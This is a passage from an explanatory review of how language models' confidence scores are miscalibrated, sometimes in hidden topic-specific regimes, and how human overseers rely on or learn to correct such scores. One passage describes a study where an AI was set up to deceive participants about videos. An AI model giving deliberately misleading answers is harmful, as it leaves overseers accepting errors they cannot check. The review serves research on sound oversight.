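The other 30 pairings had smaller gaps or none. Some models were overconfident almost everywhere, which is closer to uniform miscalibration. None of the three Qwen3 models had a noticeable gap on the medical questions. Of the 18 large gaps, 11 came from the 36 pairings on the three exams and seven from HH-RLHF, where the score is the probability that a person preferred the first reply. "Overconfident" on HH-RLHF therefore means too favourable to the first reply rather than too sure of an answer.

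A search for badly calibrated regions may find some by chance. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore shuffled the training labels for six pairings of model and dataset, which destroys any real pattern, and reran the search 20 times on each. In five of the six, the average gap after shuffling was 0.04 or less, compared with real gaps of 0.05 to 0.12. For Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF it was 0.06 compared with 0.135, so even a nearly arbitrary division of the test cases produced almost half of that gap. Searches of the real data from different random starting points found similar regions, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.98 between their estimates.

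Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mapped Qwen3-8B's answers on MMLU-Pro and found that both the overconfident and the underconfident regions contained a mixture of subjects. An overseer who sorted outcomes by subject could therefore miss these regions.

In several model families, the estimated errors varied more across inputs as models got larger. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that larger models may improve faster in some domains than in others, leaving their confidence accurate in some domains and wrong in others. The study covered only three sizes per family, none above 14 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about much larger models.

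### Correcting the score locally

The estimated error can also be used to adjust the confidence. Simply adding δ̂ could push a score below 0 or above 1, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use a correction that levels off at those limits:

- If δ̂ is negative, the new score is *f* − *f* × tanh(α|δ̂|).
- If δ̂ is positive, the new score is *f* + (1 − *f*) × tanh(αδ̂).

Here *f* is the original confidence, tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1, and α sets the strength of the correction. They choose one α for each pairing using held-back data. A single α can be a poor compromise. In the reviewer's case, the α that lowers confidence in the tax drafts from 90% to 82% raises confidence in the billing drafts only to about 91%, well short of the correct 98%.

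Local correction reduced the error in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions without harming cases where confidence had been accurate. Two standard methods that use only the confidence score were less consistent. Temperature scaling adjusts all scores with a single number that makes them more or less extreme. Isotonic regression replaces each score with the accuracy observed at similar scores, while keeping the scores in the same order. Both improved calibration on the whole test set, but within the regions they often made confidence worse on cases where it had been accurate. Local correction's advantage over isotonic regression was largest where the estimated errors varied most.

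The comparison somewhat favours local correction, because the same estimates were used to define the regions and to make the correction. But the estimates had not been fitted to the test cases, which were new.

All these results come from base models answering questions with a binary outcome. Most people use models that have had further training and often ask them for long answers that can be partly right. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe their method as a diagnostic tool and leave open-ended answers for later work.

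### What post-training does to calibration

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers usually train the model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people prefer or that a program can verify.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) proposes a reason why base models tend to be well calibrated on average. A base model is trained to give as much probability as possible to the text that actually comes next. If the answers it gives with 70% confidence were right only 60% of the time, it could improve its predictions by moving some probability away from those answers. Long training should correct an error that is so easy to fix. To make this correction, the model must be able to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up at each answer.

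To test this, they sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the confidence. If "Paris", in various wordings, makes up 70% of the answers, the confidence is 70%. On this measure, base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. The theory implies this, because models that reasoned first could not predict their answer in advance. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated with any style of answer. The test compared answers by confidence alone, so base models could do well on it and still have the hidden regimes that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found in them.

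Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that reinforcement learning repeatedly raises the probability of any answer with a slight advantage in reward until the model is nearly certain of it, regardless of how often that answer is right. They gave Qwen3-4B three kinds of further training on the same data and measured its confidence on seven tasks. For tasks with free-form answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as its confidence.

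| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The released model had already been through reinforcement learning, and another round slightly lowered its ECE, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the rise in accuracy, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning makes calibration worse. A round of supervised fine-tuning, however, can remove most of the calibration error, at least on the kinds of question used in training.

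It also shows that when a model's confidence is sharpened towards 0 and 1, an overseer can hardly adjust how much to check by moving the cut-off. On trivia questions, the released model's scores were bunched near 0 and 1, so raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of answers below it only from 25% to 31%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

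*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The model's accuracy and average confidence both rose, and a measure of its overconfidence on a high-school mathematics competition increased from 0.312 to 0.362. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that models trained this way also attempt many more of the questions they would previously have declined to answer, so overseers can lose another warning sign. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that rewarding correct answers does not produce calibration, so developers have to train for it separately.

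The damage to token probabilities doesn't necessarily extend to the confidence that models state. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models' stated confidence is better calibrated than their token probabilities. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that these models express more confidence in an answer when it is presented as their own than when the user supplies it. This may have contributed to a result in the study by Michael and colleagues, who gave models ready-made answers, about half of them deliberately wrong, and told the models that the answers were their own. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence was 96%, while GPT-o3's was 54%.

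Most studies of post-training report an average, so they give little evidence on whether it adds overconfidence evenly. Xie and colleagues' results by task suggest that the error is uneven. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B's ECE was 0.05 on school mathematics problems and 0.19 on trivia. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but the exam results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 show that models can still be underconfident on some kinds of question after post-training. Nobody appears to have run Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's search on post-trained models, so it is still unclear whether post-training removes hidden regimes or creates more of them.

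### What is known about current models

Very little has been published on how calibration varies by topic or difficulty in current frontier models. Developers could produce these figures by recording a model's confidence in each answer, since many of their benchmarks already record whether the answer is right. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 included calibration results, but the later reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked did not. The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists a section on factual hallucinations but none on confidence calibration.

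Outside researchers have filled a small part of the gap. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state the probability that each answer was right. The questions were of four kinds: spatial puzzles, calculations, recall of exact words from well-known texts, and "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on a particular day.

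Two of the models erred in different ways. Claude Opus 4.6 had an expected calibration error of 0.069 and was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with an error of 0.344, was severely overconfident on the spatial and word-recall questions but slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones. A warning that "the model is overconfident" would be wrong for Opus, and for Flash-Lite on the unknowable questions.

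The unknowable questions also show that difficulty doesn't always determine the direction of the error. The hard-easy effect would predict overconfidence on them, but the stronger models usually stated 25%, the chance of guessing one option in four, and were right far more often than that. The prompt may have encouraged the 25% answers by defining 25 as a random guess. Only the large differences are reliable, because with just 50 questions of each kind, sampling error alone can move accuracy by 7 points or more. Asking the same questions three times, as the researchers did, doesn't solve this.

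Other studies cover more questions but measure discrimination instead of calibration. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) compares how well stated confidence separates right from wrong answers in six groups of MMLU subjects, using 1,500 questions and 33 models. It treats only the highest and lowest subject groups across all the models as a reliable pattern, so it gives little guidance on any particular model. Such data can also easily mislead. An earlier version reported an unusual profile for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B, but the analysis software had filled in 980 of that model's 1,500 confidence values with a default of 50.

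An older open model's confidence can be much more informative in some domains than in others. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) measured how much information a model's confidence carries about whether its trivia answers are right. All four models tested had their lowest value in science and technology. Gemma-2's value was 0.079 there and 0.275 in its strongest domain, so a confidence cut-off that finds errors well in one domain may find few in another.

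Pooling easy and hard questions in one test can hide poor calibration on the hard ones. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B in six domains, from languages and rivers, where it was nearly always right, to regions and awards, where it did much worse. The easy domains dominate the pooled result, so an overseer who works mainly with hard cases could see much worse calibration than the published average suggests.

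## Automation bias and uniformly miscalibrated confidence

A language model that is overconfident on tax and underconfident on billing can mislead a reviewer only if the reviewer acts on its confidence. Researchers have mostly tested whether people do this by using uniform errors, raising or lowering all the scores together and checking whether people's decisions change accordingly. Older research on pilots and other operators of automated systems suggests that their decisions will change.

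### Automation bias

Human-factors researchers distinguish two kinds of error that automation bias causes. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the automation gave no warning, as when a pilot overlooks a fault that the alarm system also missed. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because the system reports a fire. Confidence displays can lead to both. A reviewer makes an omission error by leaving an incorrect tax draft unread because it carries no warning, and a commission error by reading the draft, doubting it and approving it anyway because the AI reported 90% confidence.

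*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that usually works. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the automated task competes with the manual ones for their attention. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners. Practice does not eliminate complacency, and training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

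In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers tracked a target, managed fuel and supervised an automated engine monitor at the same time. They caught far fewer of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. They supervised the monitor well when that was their only task. An AI that handles common kinds of case well builds up a similarly steady record, and a busy overseer may then stop looking closely at the rare kinds it handles badly.

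In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), some participants answered questions about videos with help from an AI set up to deceive them. They typically accepted its answers, and their accuracy dropped considerably. Those who had not watched the relevant part of the video had little to check the answers against, yet they remained just as confident in what they submitted.

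Showing case-by-case confidence can reduce such errors. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator, with a neural network helping them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other half saw its continually updated confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, more often reversed their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the system's accuracy more precisely.

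Knowing only the overall reliability is like having the earlier score that was the same for every answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can use a score that varies from case to case, but it doesn't show how much they would have been harmed if every score had been ten points too high.

### Confidence ten points too high or too low

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested errors of that size in two online experiments with 126 people each. Participants looked at a photo and decided whether it showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw the AI's answer, with its confidence as a percentage and on a coloured bar, and gave a final answer. People working alone got about 65% of the photos right. The AI got 70% right in every group, but its average confidence was 60% for a third of the participants,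 70% for another third and 80% for the rest.

Each participant practised on 10 photos, answered a survey and then judged 30 more photos without feedback. In the first experiment, participants got no feedback during practice either. In the survey, they said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of the people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one answered correctly, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the three groups.

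Their decisions did differ. In this table, the last three rows come from the second experiment, in which Li and colleagues told participants about the AI's calibration:

| Experiment | AI's average confidence | Adopted the AI's answer | Switched to a wrong AI answer | Did not switch to a right AI answer | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 1 | 70% | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
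| 1 | 80% | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 2 | 60% | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 2 | 70% | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 2 | 80% | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

The figures for not switching to a right answer are high in every row, apparently because they include photos for which the participant had already chosen it. Only the differences between rows are informative.

In the first experiment, people with the overconfident AI switched to wrong answers more often than people with the calibrated AI, but did not switch to right answers more often. People with the underconfident AI passed up more right answers. Each kind of miscalibration lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, or roughly one and a half photos out of 30. That loss is 40% to 45% of the benefit people got from the calibrated AI.

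People adopted the AI's answers 40% of the time when it showed 60% confidence and 70% of the time when it showed 80%, although it was equally accurate in both cases. This is how people would behave if they took the scores at face value. Someone who expects to be right 65% of the time has reason to keep their own answer when the AI shows 60% and to adopt the AI's when it shows 80%.

In this study, "calibrated" means only that the AI's average confidence score matched its overall accuracy. Individual scores varied by up to 15 points around that average, and the design did not require the AI to be right more often when its score was higher. The "calibrated" AI could have been too confident about some kinds of photo and not confident enough about others, as long as the errors cancelled out. The experiments therefore measure the effect of shifting the whole set of scores up or down, and they cannot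 compare it with the effect of hidden regimes.

### Telling people that the scores are wrong

In the second experiment, a message before the practice photos told participants which kind of AI they would work with. They had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and tick a box to confirm they had understood. They also learned the right answer after each practice photo, and saw the AI's accuracy and their own at the end. About 75% of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the direction of its error.

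Someone who knew the size of the error could have added or subtracted ten points and done as well as people with the calibrated AI. Instead, participants lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its scores. On a seven-point scale, trust in the overconfident AI's predictions was 4.4, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment, even though the AI was just as accurate. People switched to fewer of its answers, both wrong and right, so their gain in accuracy was about the same as without the warning.

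When people were told that the AI was underconfident, their trust in its predictions fell from 5.0 to 4.4, even though the message meant that the AI was right more often than it claimed. They also didn't adopt its answers significantly more often. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would judge a coworker, whose overconfidence can look like arrogance and whose underconfidence can look like a lack of skill.

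The wording of the message may also have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the actual one. The message gave no figure for the AI that participants were about to use, and ten practice photos are too few to distinguish 70% accuracy from 80%. Participants therefore knew that the AI was overconfident but had to guess by how much.

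These results weaken the case that uniform miscalibration is the milder fault. In the earlier cost example, the uniformly overconfident display had an advantage only once the overseer had learned what its scores meant. The photo experiment shows that knowing about the error is not enough, because people also have to correct the score by the right amount and keep relying on the answers. Longer experience with a system might teach them to do both.

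### When the number makes little difference

Displayed confidence had much weaker effects in other experiments. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested whether correcting a miscalibrated score changes what people do. In one experiment, 150 crowd workers saw a rain forecast for each of 20 days, rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, and then learned whether it had rained. In another, participants rated how likely they were to approve a loan, saw the predicted chance of repayment, and could then revise their rating.

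Recalibration cut the rain forecaster's expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008. The original error was about as large as the errors Li and colleagues created on purpose. Even so, people said they trusted the two versions about equally, and calibration alone didn't make their decisions follow the predictions more closely.

Nizri and colleagues had more success when they made the calibrated probabilities more extreme. They relied on prospect theory, an account of decisions under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. According to the theory, people act as if high probabilities were lower than stated and low ones higher. The usual formula for the weight that a stated probability *p* receives is

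*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

where a smaller γ means more distortion. With γ = 0.71, an estimate for Americans, people treat a stated 90% like 79% and a stated 10% like 17%. Nizri and colleagues approximately reversed the formula, so that a true 79% would appear on the screen as about 90%. Participants' decisions then tracked the predictions more closely than with any of the other displays.

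This complicates the idea that people take scores at face value, because a person may understand "90%" correctly and still give it too little weight. But Nizri and colleagues measured how closely people followed the predictions, and following an AI more closely improves decisions only when the AI is more accurate than the person.

A confidence score can also change which answers people accept without improving their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions were no better overall. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for the people, so knowing when to doubt the AI didn't help them find the right answer. The paper also describes an experiment in which hedged answers made people less likely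 to accept the AI's advice but no more accurate. The hedges seem to have reduced reliance on right and wrong answers alike.

People may also give more weight to the accuracy they have seen from an AI than to its stated confidence. Rechkemmer and Yin found that stated confidence affected whether people believed an AI's answers were correct, but observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers. People who have seen an AI perform well might therefore accept its answers whether its stated confidence is low or high.

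*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) compared showing people an AI's confidence with hiding it. In the experiment, 135 people sorted blurred images into 16 categories with help from an AI that was less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. Some saw only the AI's top choice, while others saw its confidence in all 16 categories as shades of green. Everyone learned the right answer after each image.

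Showing people the AI's confidence had small effects, and their direction depended on the AI. With the best AI, seeing its confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14%, which would take someone from 80% accuracy to about 82%. With the worst AI, it lowered the odds by 23%, which would take the same person from 80% to about 75%. People with the worst AI also changed their answers more often when they could see its confidence.

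Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the worst AI's confidence misled people because it was the most poorly calibrated of the three. They can't tell whether poor calibration or low accuracy was responsible, because the same AI had both. The confidence display also showed people the AI's second and third choices along with a score.

Experts who can judge an answer for themselves may hardly use an AI's confidence score. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players competed in teams, each with two AI teammates. On some questions, a team's players agreed on an answer, saw the two AIs' suggestions with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. One of the researchers watched the recordings and noted the reasons teams gave for their decisions.

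When teams revised an answer with the AIs' help, they followed agreement between the AIs in 55% of decisions and their own knowledge in 35%. They followed the confidence scores in only 2.2%, and those decisions were right 52% of the time. These figures rely on the reasons teams spoke aloud, which can miss influences that nobody mentions, but confidence also didn't strongly predict which answers teams switched to. One team correctly chose an answer marked 80% confident over one marked 95% because the explanation for the 80% answer cited the question itself.

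The players had good reason to ignore the scores. Different people had built the 16 AIs in the tournaments, so 90% confidence from one didn't mean the same as 90% from another, and when the AIs disagreed with the players, choosing by confidence was close to guessing. Confident mistakes could also make players distrust an AI. After one AI interrupted a question to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, when the correct answer was Christ, the team immediately asked to mute it for the rest of the game.

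High confidence can seem to drive people away from an AI's verdict. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), an AI classified people as truthful or deceptive with varying confidence. Participants' own judgements were on average about 6 points away from the less accurate of two AIs when it gave an indecisive verdict of "deceptive", and about 40 points away when it was very confident. Part of this increase is arithmetic, because an answer near the middle of the scale is further from a more extreme verdict. But participants were only about 23 points away from equally confident verdicts of "truthful", so they seem to have been especially reluctant to accept a confident accusation.

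These results fit together if people rely on a confidence score mainly when they have little else to go on. In Li and Steyvers's dot experiment, the score was the only useful information, and people at first took it roughly at face value. The photo task was hard for most participants, who got no feedback while judging the 30 photos, and the score affected them strongly. The trivia players had their own knowledge, two AIs to compare and explanations to read, and the score hardly affected them. The premise that overseers take scores at face value is therefore most plausible for people who cannot easily judge the output themselves, such as a reviewer who knows billing well but not cross-border tax. If the AI is overconfident on cross-border tax, this reviewer will probably rely on the score most where it is too high.

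### When exaggerated confidence improves decisions

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found that people's final answers were more accurate when they saw advice with exaggerated confidence than when they saw roughly calibrated advice. The study used four tasks, each with 32 two-choice questions. Participants had to identify the period of a painting, the city in a photo, whether an online comment was sarcastic, and a person's income level from census data.

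Participants answered by placing a pointer on a scale between the two possible answers. They then saw the advice marked on the same scale and could move their pointer. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, used as a stand-in for an AI. Participants knew it was right about 80% of the time. Its expected calibration error was 0.074.

Vodrahalli and colleagues describe people's use of advice as two steps. The first, activation, is whether a person changes their answer at all. People did so about half the time, from 35% of answers about sarcasm to 56% of answers about cities. The second, integration, is how far they move once they decide to change. Two small neural networks predicted these steps from the person's first answer, the advice, and details such as age and sex. The predicted shift was largest when confident advice contradicted the first answer.

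They then used this model to search for the confidence display that would lead to the best final answers. The search worked with log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0 at 50% and about 2.2 at 90%. The display changed the log-odds of the recommended answer by a simple rule:

new log-odds = α × old log-odds + β

Here α stretches the differences between scores, and β raises them all. For example, with α = 1 and β = 1, advice at 60% appears as 80%, advice at 90% appears as 96%, and no advice appears below 73%. The search produced a large β, so even weak advice looked fairly confident. The miscalibration is uniform because the rule keeps the scores in the same order, and anyone who knew α and β could reverse it.

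New American participants, 50 for each task, saw either the original or the exaggerated advice. Exaggeration improved accuracy in nearly all the tasks. Vodrahalli and colleagues then repeated the painting and city tasks with 50 British participants each. Exaggerated advice improved their final accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The improvement across both countries was statistically significant (p = 0.009), though only about 25 people in each country saw each version of a task.

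Li and colleagues found that overconfidence made people less accurate, but their AI was only slightly better than the participants. Suppose the person and the AI make mistakes independently, and exactly one of them is right about a question. In the painting task, where the advice was 90% accurate and people alone were 64% accurate, the advice would be right in 84% of these cases. In Li and colleagues' photo task, where the accuracies were 70% and 65%, it would be right in only 56%. Getting people to defer more often would therefore help a lot in the painting task but very little in the photo task.

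Exaggeration improved decisions because it offset people's tendency to make too little use of good advice. It could make decisions worse where the AI is less accurate than the person. The reviewer in the earlier example would do worse than the AI on billing questions but better on tax questions, so exaggerating all of the AI's scores would improve the billing answers and make the tax answers worse.

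Vodrahalli and colleagues say their method is not yet suitable for practical use. They didn't test experts, and participants got no feedback on individual questions. People who saw how often the exaggerated advice was wrong might learn to discount it, and the benefit could then disappear.

### When a miscalibrated display teaches better calibration

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested a different outcome, whether seeing an AI's probabilities helps people judge their own certainty later, without the AI. In this experiment, by contrast, confidence that was too low had the better effect.

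In the experiment, 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 images and were shown the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each judgement. In the final test, they judged 180 images without AI or feedback, for a bonus that depended on their Brier score.

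The AI was right on about 94% of the images, and each participant saw its predictions in one of three forms:

- The original probabilities were too cautious for such an accurate system, because its developers had trained it on probability judgements made by people. Their calibration loss, the part of the Brier score that measures miscalibration, was 0.036.
- The recalibrated probabilities had a calibration loss of only 0.005. Over 80% of them were at or below 10% or at or above 90%.
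- The third form was just the label "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the original, cautious AI improved people's calibration. The calibration loss of the novices who saw it fell from 0.063 beforehand to 0.041 in the final test, while the other two groups hardly changed. The novices had started out far too certain. They classified about 70% of the images correctly, but almost half of their estimates were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher. The original AI's caution suited their ability better than its own. The recalibrated AI was even more certain than the novices, which its accuracy justified, but it gave them no reason to become more cautious.

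The novices learned to be less certain in general but not which kinds of cell were difficult. Their accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points in all three groups, with no sign of a difference between them. After the researchers adjusted for each person's overall level of certainty, the estimates were only slightly more informative than before the AI. They were no more informative for people who had seen the AI's probabilities for a hundred examples, which varied from cell to cell, than for people who had seen only labels.

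People took the final test without the AI, so it couldn't measure whether they accepted the AI's right answers or caught its wrong ones. The experiment therefore isn't evidence that underconfident displays improve oversight, and it doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' finding that people with an underconfident AI rejected too much good advice. It is indirectly relevant to oversight, because people are more likely to follow a confident AI when they are unsure of their own answer. An overseer who is too sure of their own judgement may overrule the AI too often, and a cautious display might make them do so less. The final test came in the same session as the training, so it is unknown how long the improvement would last.

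## Whether overseers can learn to correct a misleading score

People in the city-photo experiment didn't learn to correct the AI's scores, but they had only ten practice photos with feedback. Li and Steyvers gave people 50 answers to learn from and told them the truth after each one.

### Fifty answers with immediate feedback

In the dot experiment, participants learned immediately whether they had judged the AI's verdict correctly, and earned a cent if they had. The AI was right half the time, so anyone who always gave the same judgement would score about 50%.

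Each participant worked with one of four versions of the AI. With the standard version, a score above 50% meant that the AI was probably right. The overconfident version's scores were uniformly higher, which moved the best cut-off to 75%, and the underconfident version's were uniformly lower, which moved it to 25%. The reversed version was more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

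| Version of the AI | Best cut-off | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 50%, with low scores meaning "right" | 42% | 69% |

Someone who knew the best cut-off from the start would have been correct about 97% of the time.

People with the overconfident AI learned to reject most of its wrong answers while still accepting most of its right ones, whereas people in the photo experiment simply became more suspicious after a warning. In the first ten trials, people with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers. In the last ten, they accepted 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones.

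Many people did not learn to use the reversed score. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of the group shown it were correct at most 60% of the time, compared with under 15% of each of the other groups. Li and Steyvers's fitted curves suggest that the 44% had stopped using the score, rather than still believing that high confidence meant high accuracy.

However, the scores in this experiment were unusually easy to learn. The published settings imply that the overconfident AI was right on about 1% of the answers it showed with 60% confidence and about 95% of those it showed with 80%. Even the "standard" scores weren't calibrated, since answers shown with 60% confidence were right about 96% of the time. All four versions separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. The reversed version would have matched the other three, which had an AUROC above 0.99, if its scores had been inverted. Yona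 and colleagues report far lower AUROC values for language models, so an overseer of a real model would learn much less from each outcome.

### A smaller error that people did not correct

In *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, Stanciu and Fiser (2022) tested a subtler error and got a different result. Their 60 participants watched two advisers, supposedly other people, guess 120 times whether an alien was on the left or the right. Each adviser marked a guess and a confidence level on a slider, and participants then saw the correct answer. After every 30 guesses, they also saw how many guesses each adviser had got right and how confident each had been on average.

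Participants then placed 60 bets without seeing the pictures or getting feedback. The advisers disagreed on every bet, so participants had to decide whom to follow. In the main test, the two advisers were equally accurate, but one was calibrated and the other's confidence was about 15 points too high or too low. The best strategy was to correct for this error and then follow whichever adviser's confidence was higher.

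On average, participants facing an overconfident adviser made no correction, though individuals varied widely. Those facing an underconfident adviser shifted by about 4 points in the wrong direction, towards the calibrated adviser, who sounded surer. But when two advisers had the same confidence and different accuracy, participants shifted by 13 points, close to the ideal 15. They had evidently noticed how often each adviser was right, but they didn't compare that with the adviser's confidence.

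Several differences could explain why Li and Steyvers's participants did better. They made a judgement on every trial and got paid for it, while Stanciu and Fiser's participants only watched during the learning phase. They also followed one adviser instead of two, and its errors were much more obvious. Only about 30 people faced each kind of adviser in Stanciu and Fiser's study, so the result needs repeating, as they acknowledge. Still, it shows that people can fail to correct even a constant error after seeing plenty of outcomes.

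### How the learning model works

Li and Steyvers explain their results with a model in which each person has a curve that turns displayed confidence *c* into perceived accuracy *v*:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

The two logarithms are log-odds, so the curve becomes a straight line on that scale. The intercept *b* is baseline trust, which raises or lowers perceived accuracy at every score. The slope *w* is sensitivity, or how strongly the person responds to differences in confidence. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the score at face value. Participants started with averages of about *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69.

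After each answer, the person compares what happened with what they expected. The prediction error is δ = *g* − *v*, where *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Both parts of the curve then move in proportion to the error:

new *b* = *b* + α_b × δ

new *w* = *w* + α_w × δ × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

The learning rates α_b and α_w set the size of the steps, and each has one value for right answers and another for wrong ones.

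Suppose a new participant sees an answer at 90% from the overconfident AI. The log-odds of 90% are 2.20, so the participant's log-odds are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, which is a perceived accuracy of 89%. The answer turns out to be wrong, so δ = −0.89. In this group, the estimated learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for sensitivity:

new *b* = 0.60 + 0.46 × (−0.89) = 0.19

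new *w* = 0.69 + 0.05 × (−0.89) × 2.20 = 0.59

The participant will now read 90% as about 82%. The same mistake also changes how they read scores they didn't see on that trial. For example, they will now read 50% as 55%, down from 65%.

Repeated steps like this one gradually brought people's readings closer to the truth. The next table uses the average curves for the overconfident AI at the start and end of the experiment:

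| Confidence shown | Share of answers right | Perceived accuracy at the start | Perceived accuracy after 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 71% | 32% |
| 80% | 95% | 83% | 88% |

The model matched 75% of participants' choices. But participants only said "correct" or "wrong", and the model treats a person who says "correct" to 80% of the answers at a given score as believing that 80% of them are right. Someone who used a firm cut-off but occasionally slipped would give much the same responses. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people learned where to put the cut-off than that they learned the probabilities.

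### Why feedback may not expose a hidden regime

The model uses a single curve for all cases, which was enough for the dots because only the score distinguished one answer from another. The reviewer's drafts also differ by subject, and a 90% mark means 98% on billing and 82% on tax. What follows is an inference from the model. Li and Steyvers didn't test this inference, because none of their AIs had regimes or was calibrated.

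Take a score that is calibrated on average, and a learner who reads it at face value, so that *v* = *c*. With probability *c* the AI is right and the prediction error is 1 − *c*. With probability 1 − *c* it is wrong and the prediction error is −*c*. The average error is

*c* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *c*) × (−*c*) = 0

If the learner gives good and bad surprises equal weight, *b* and *w* don't change on average. Of every 100 drafts marked 90%, 90 raise the reviewer's trust by a small step and 10 lower it by a step nine times as large, so the curve fluctuates from draft to draft but the steps cancel out. If drafts marked 90% were right only 70% of the time, the average error would be −0.2, and trust in that mark would fall until it matched the 70% accuracy.

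Feedback can even make a reviewer's judgment worse on some kinds of case. Suppose a cautious reviewer initially treats drafts marked 90% as 82% likely to be right, which is correct for tax drafts. Across all kinds of draft, 90% turn out to be right, 8 percentage points more than the reviewer expected, so the reviewer's trust rises towards 90%, which is too high for the tax drafts.

The result depends on people weighing good and bad surprises equally, which they don't always do. Li and Steyvers estimated roughly equal weights for the standard and reversed AIs, but not for the other two. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that feedback tended to raise people's reliance on an AI over time but lowered it after a bad experience.

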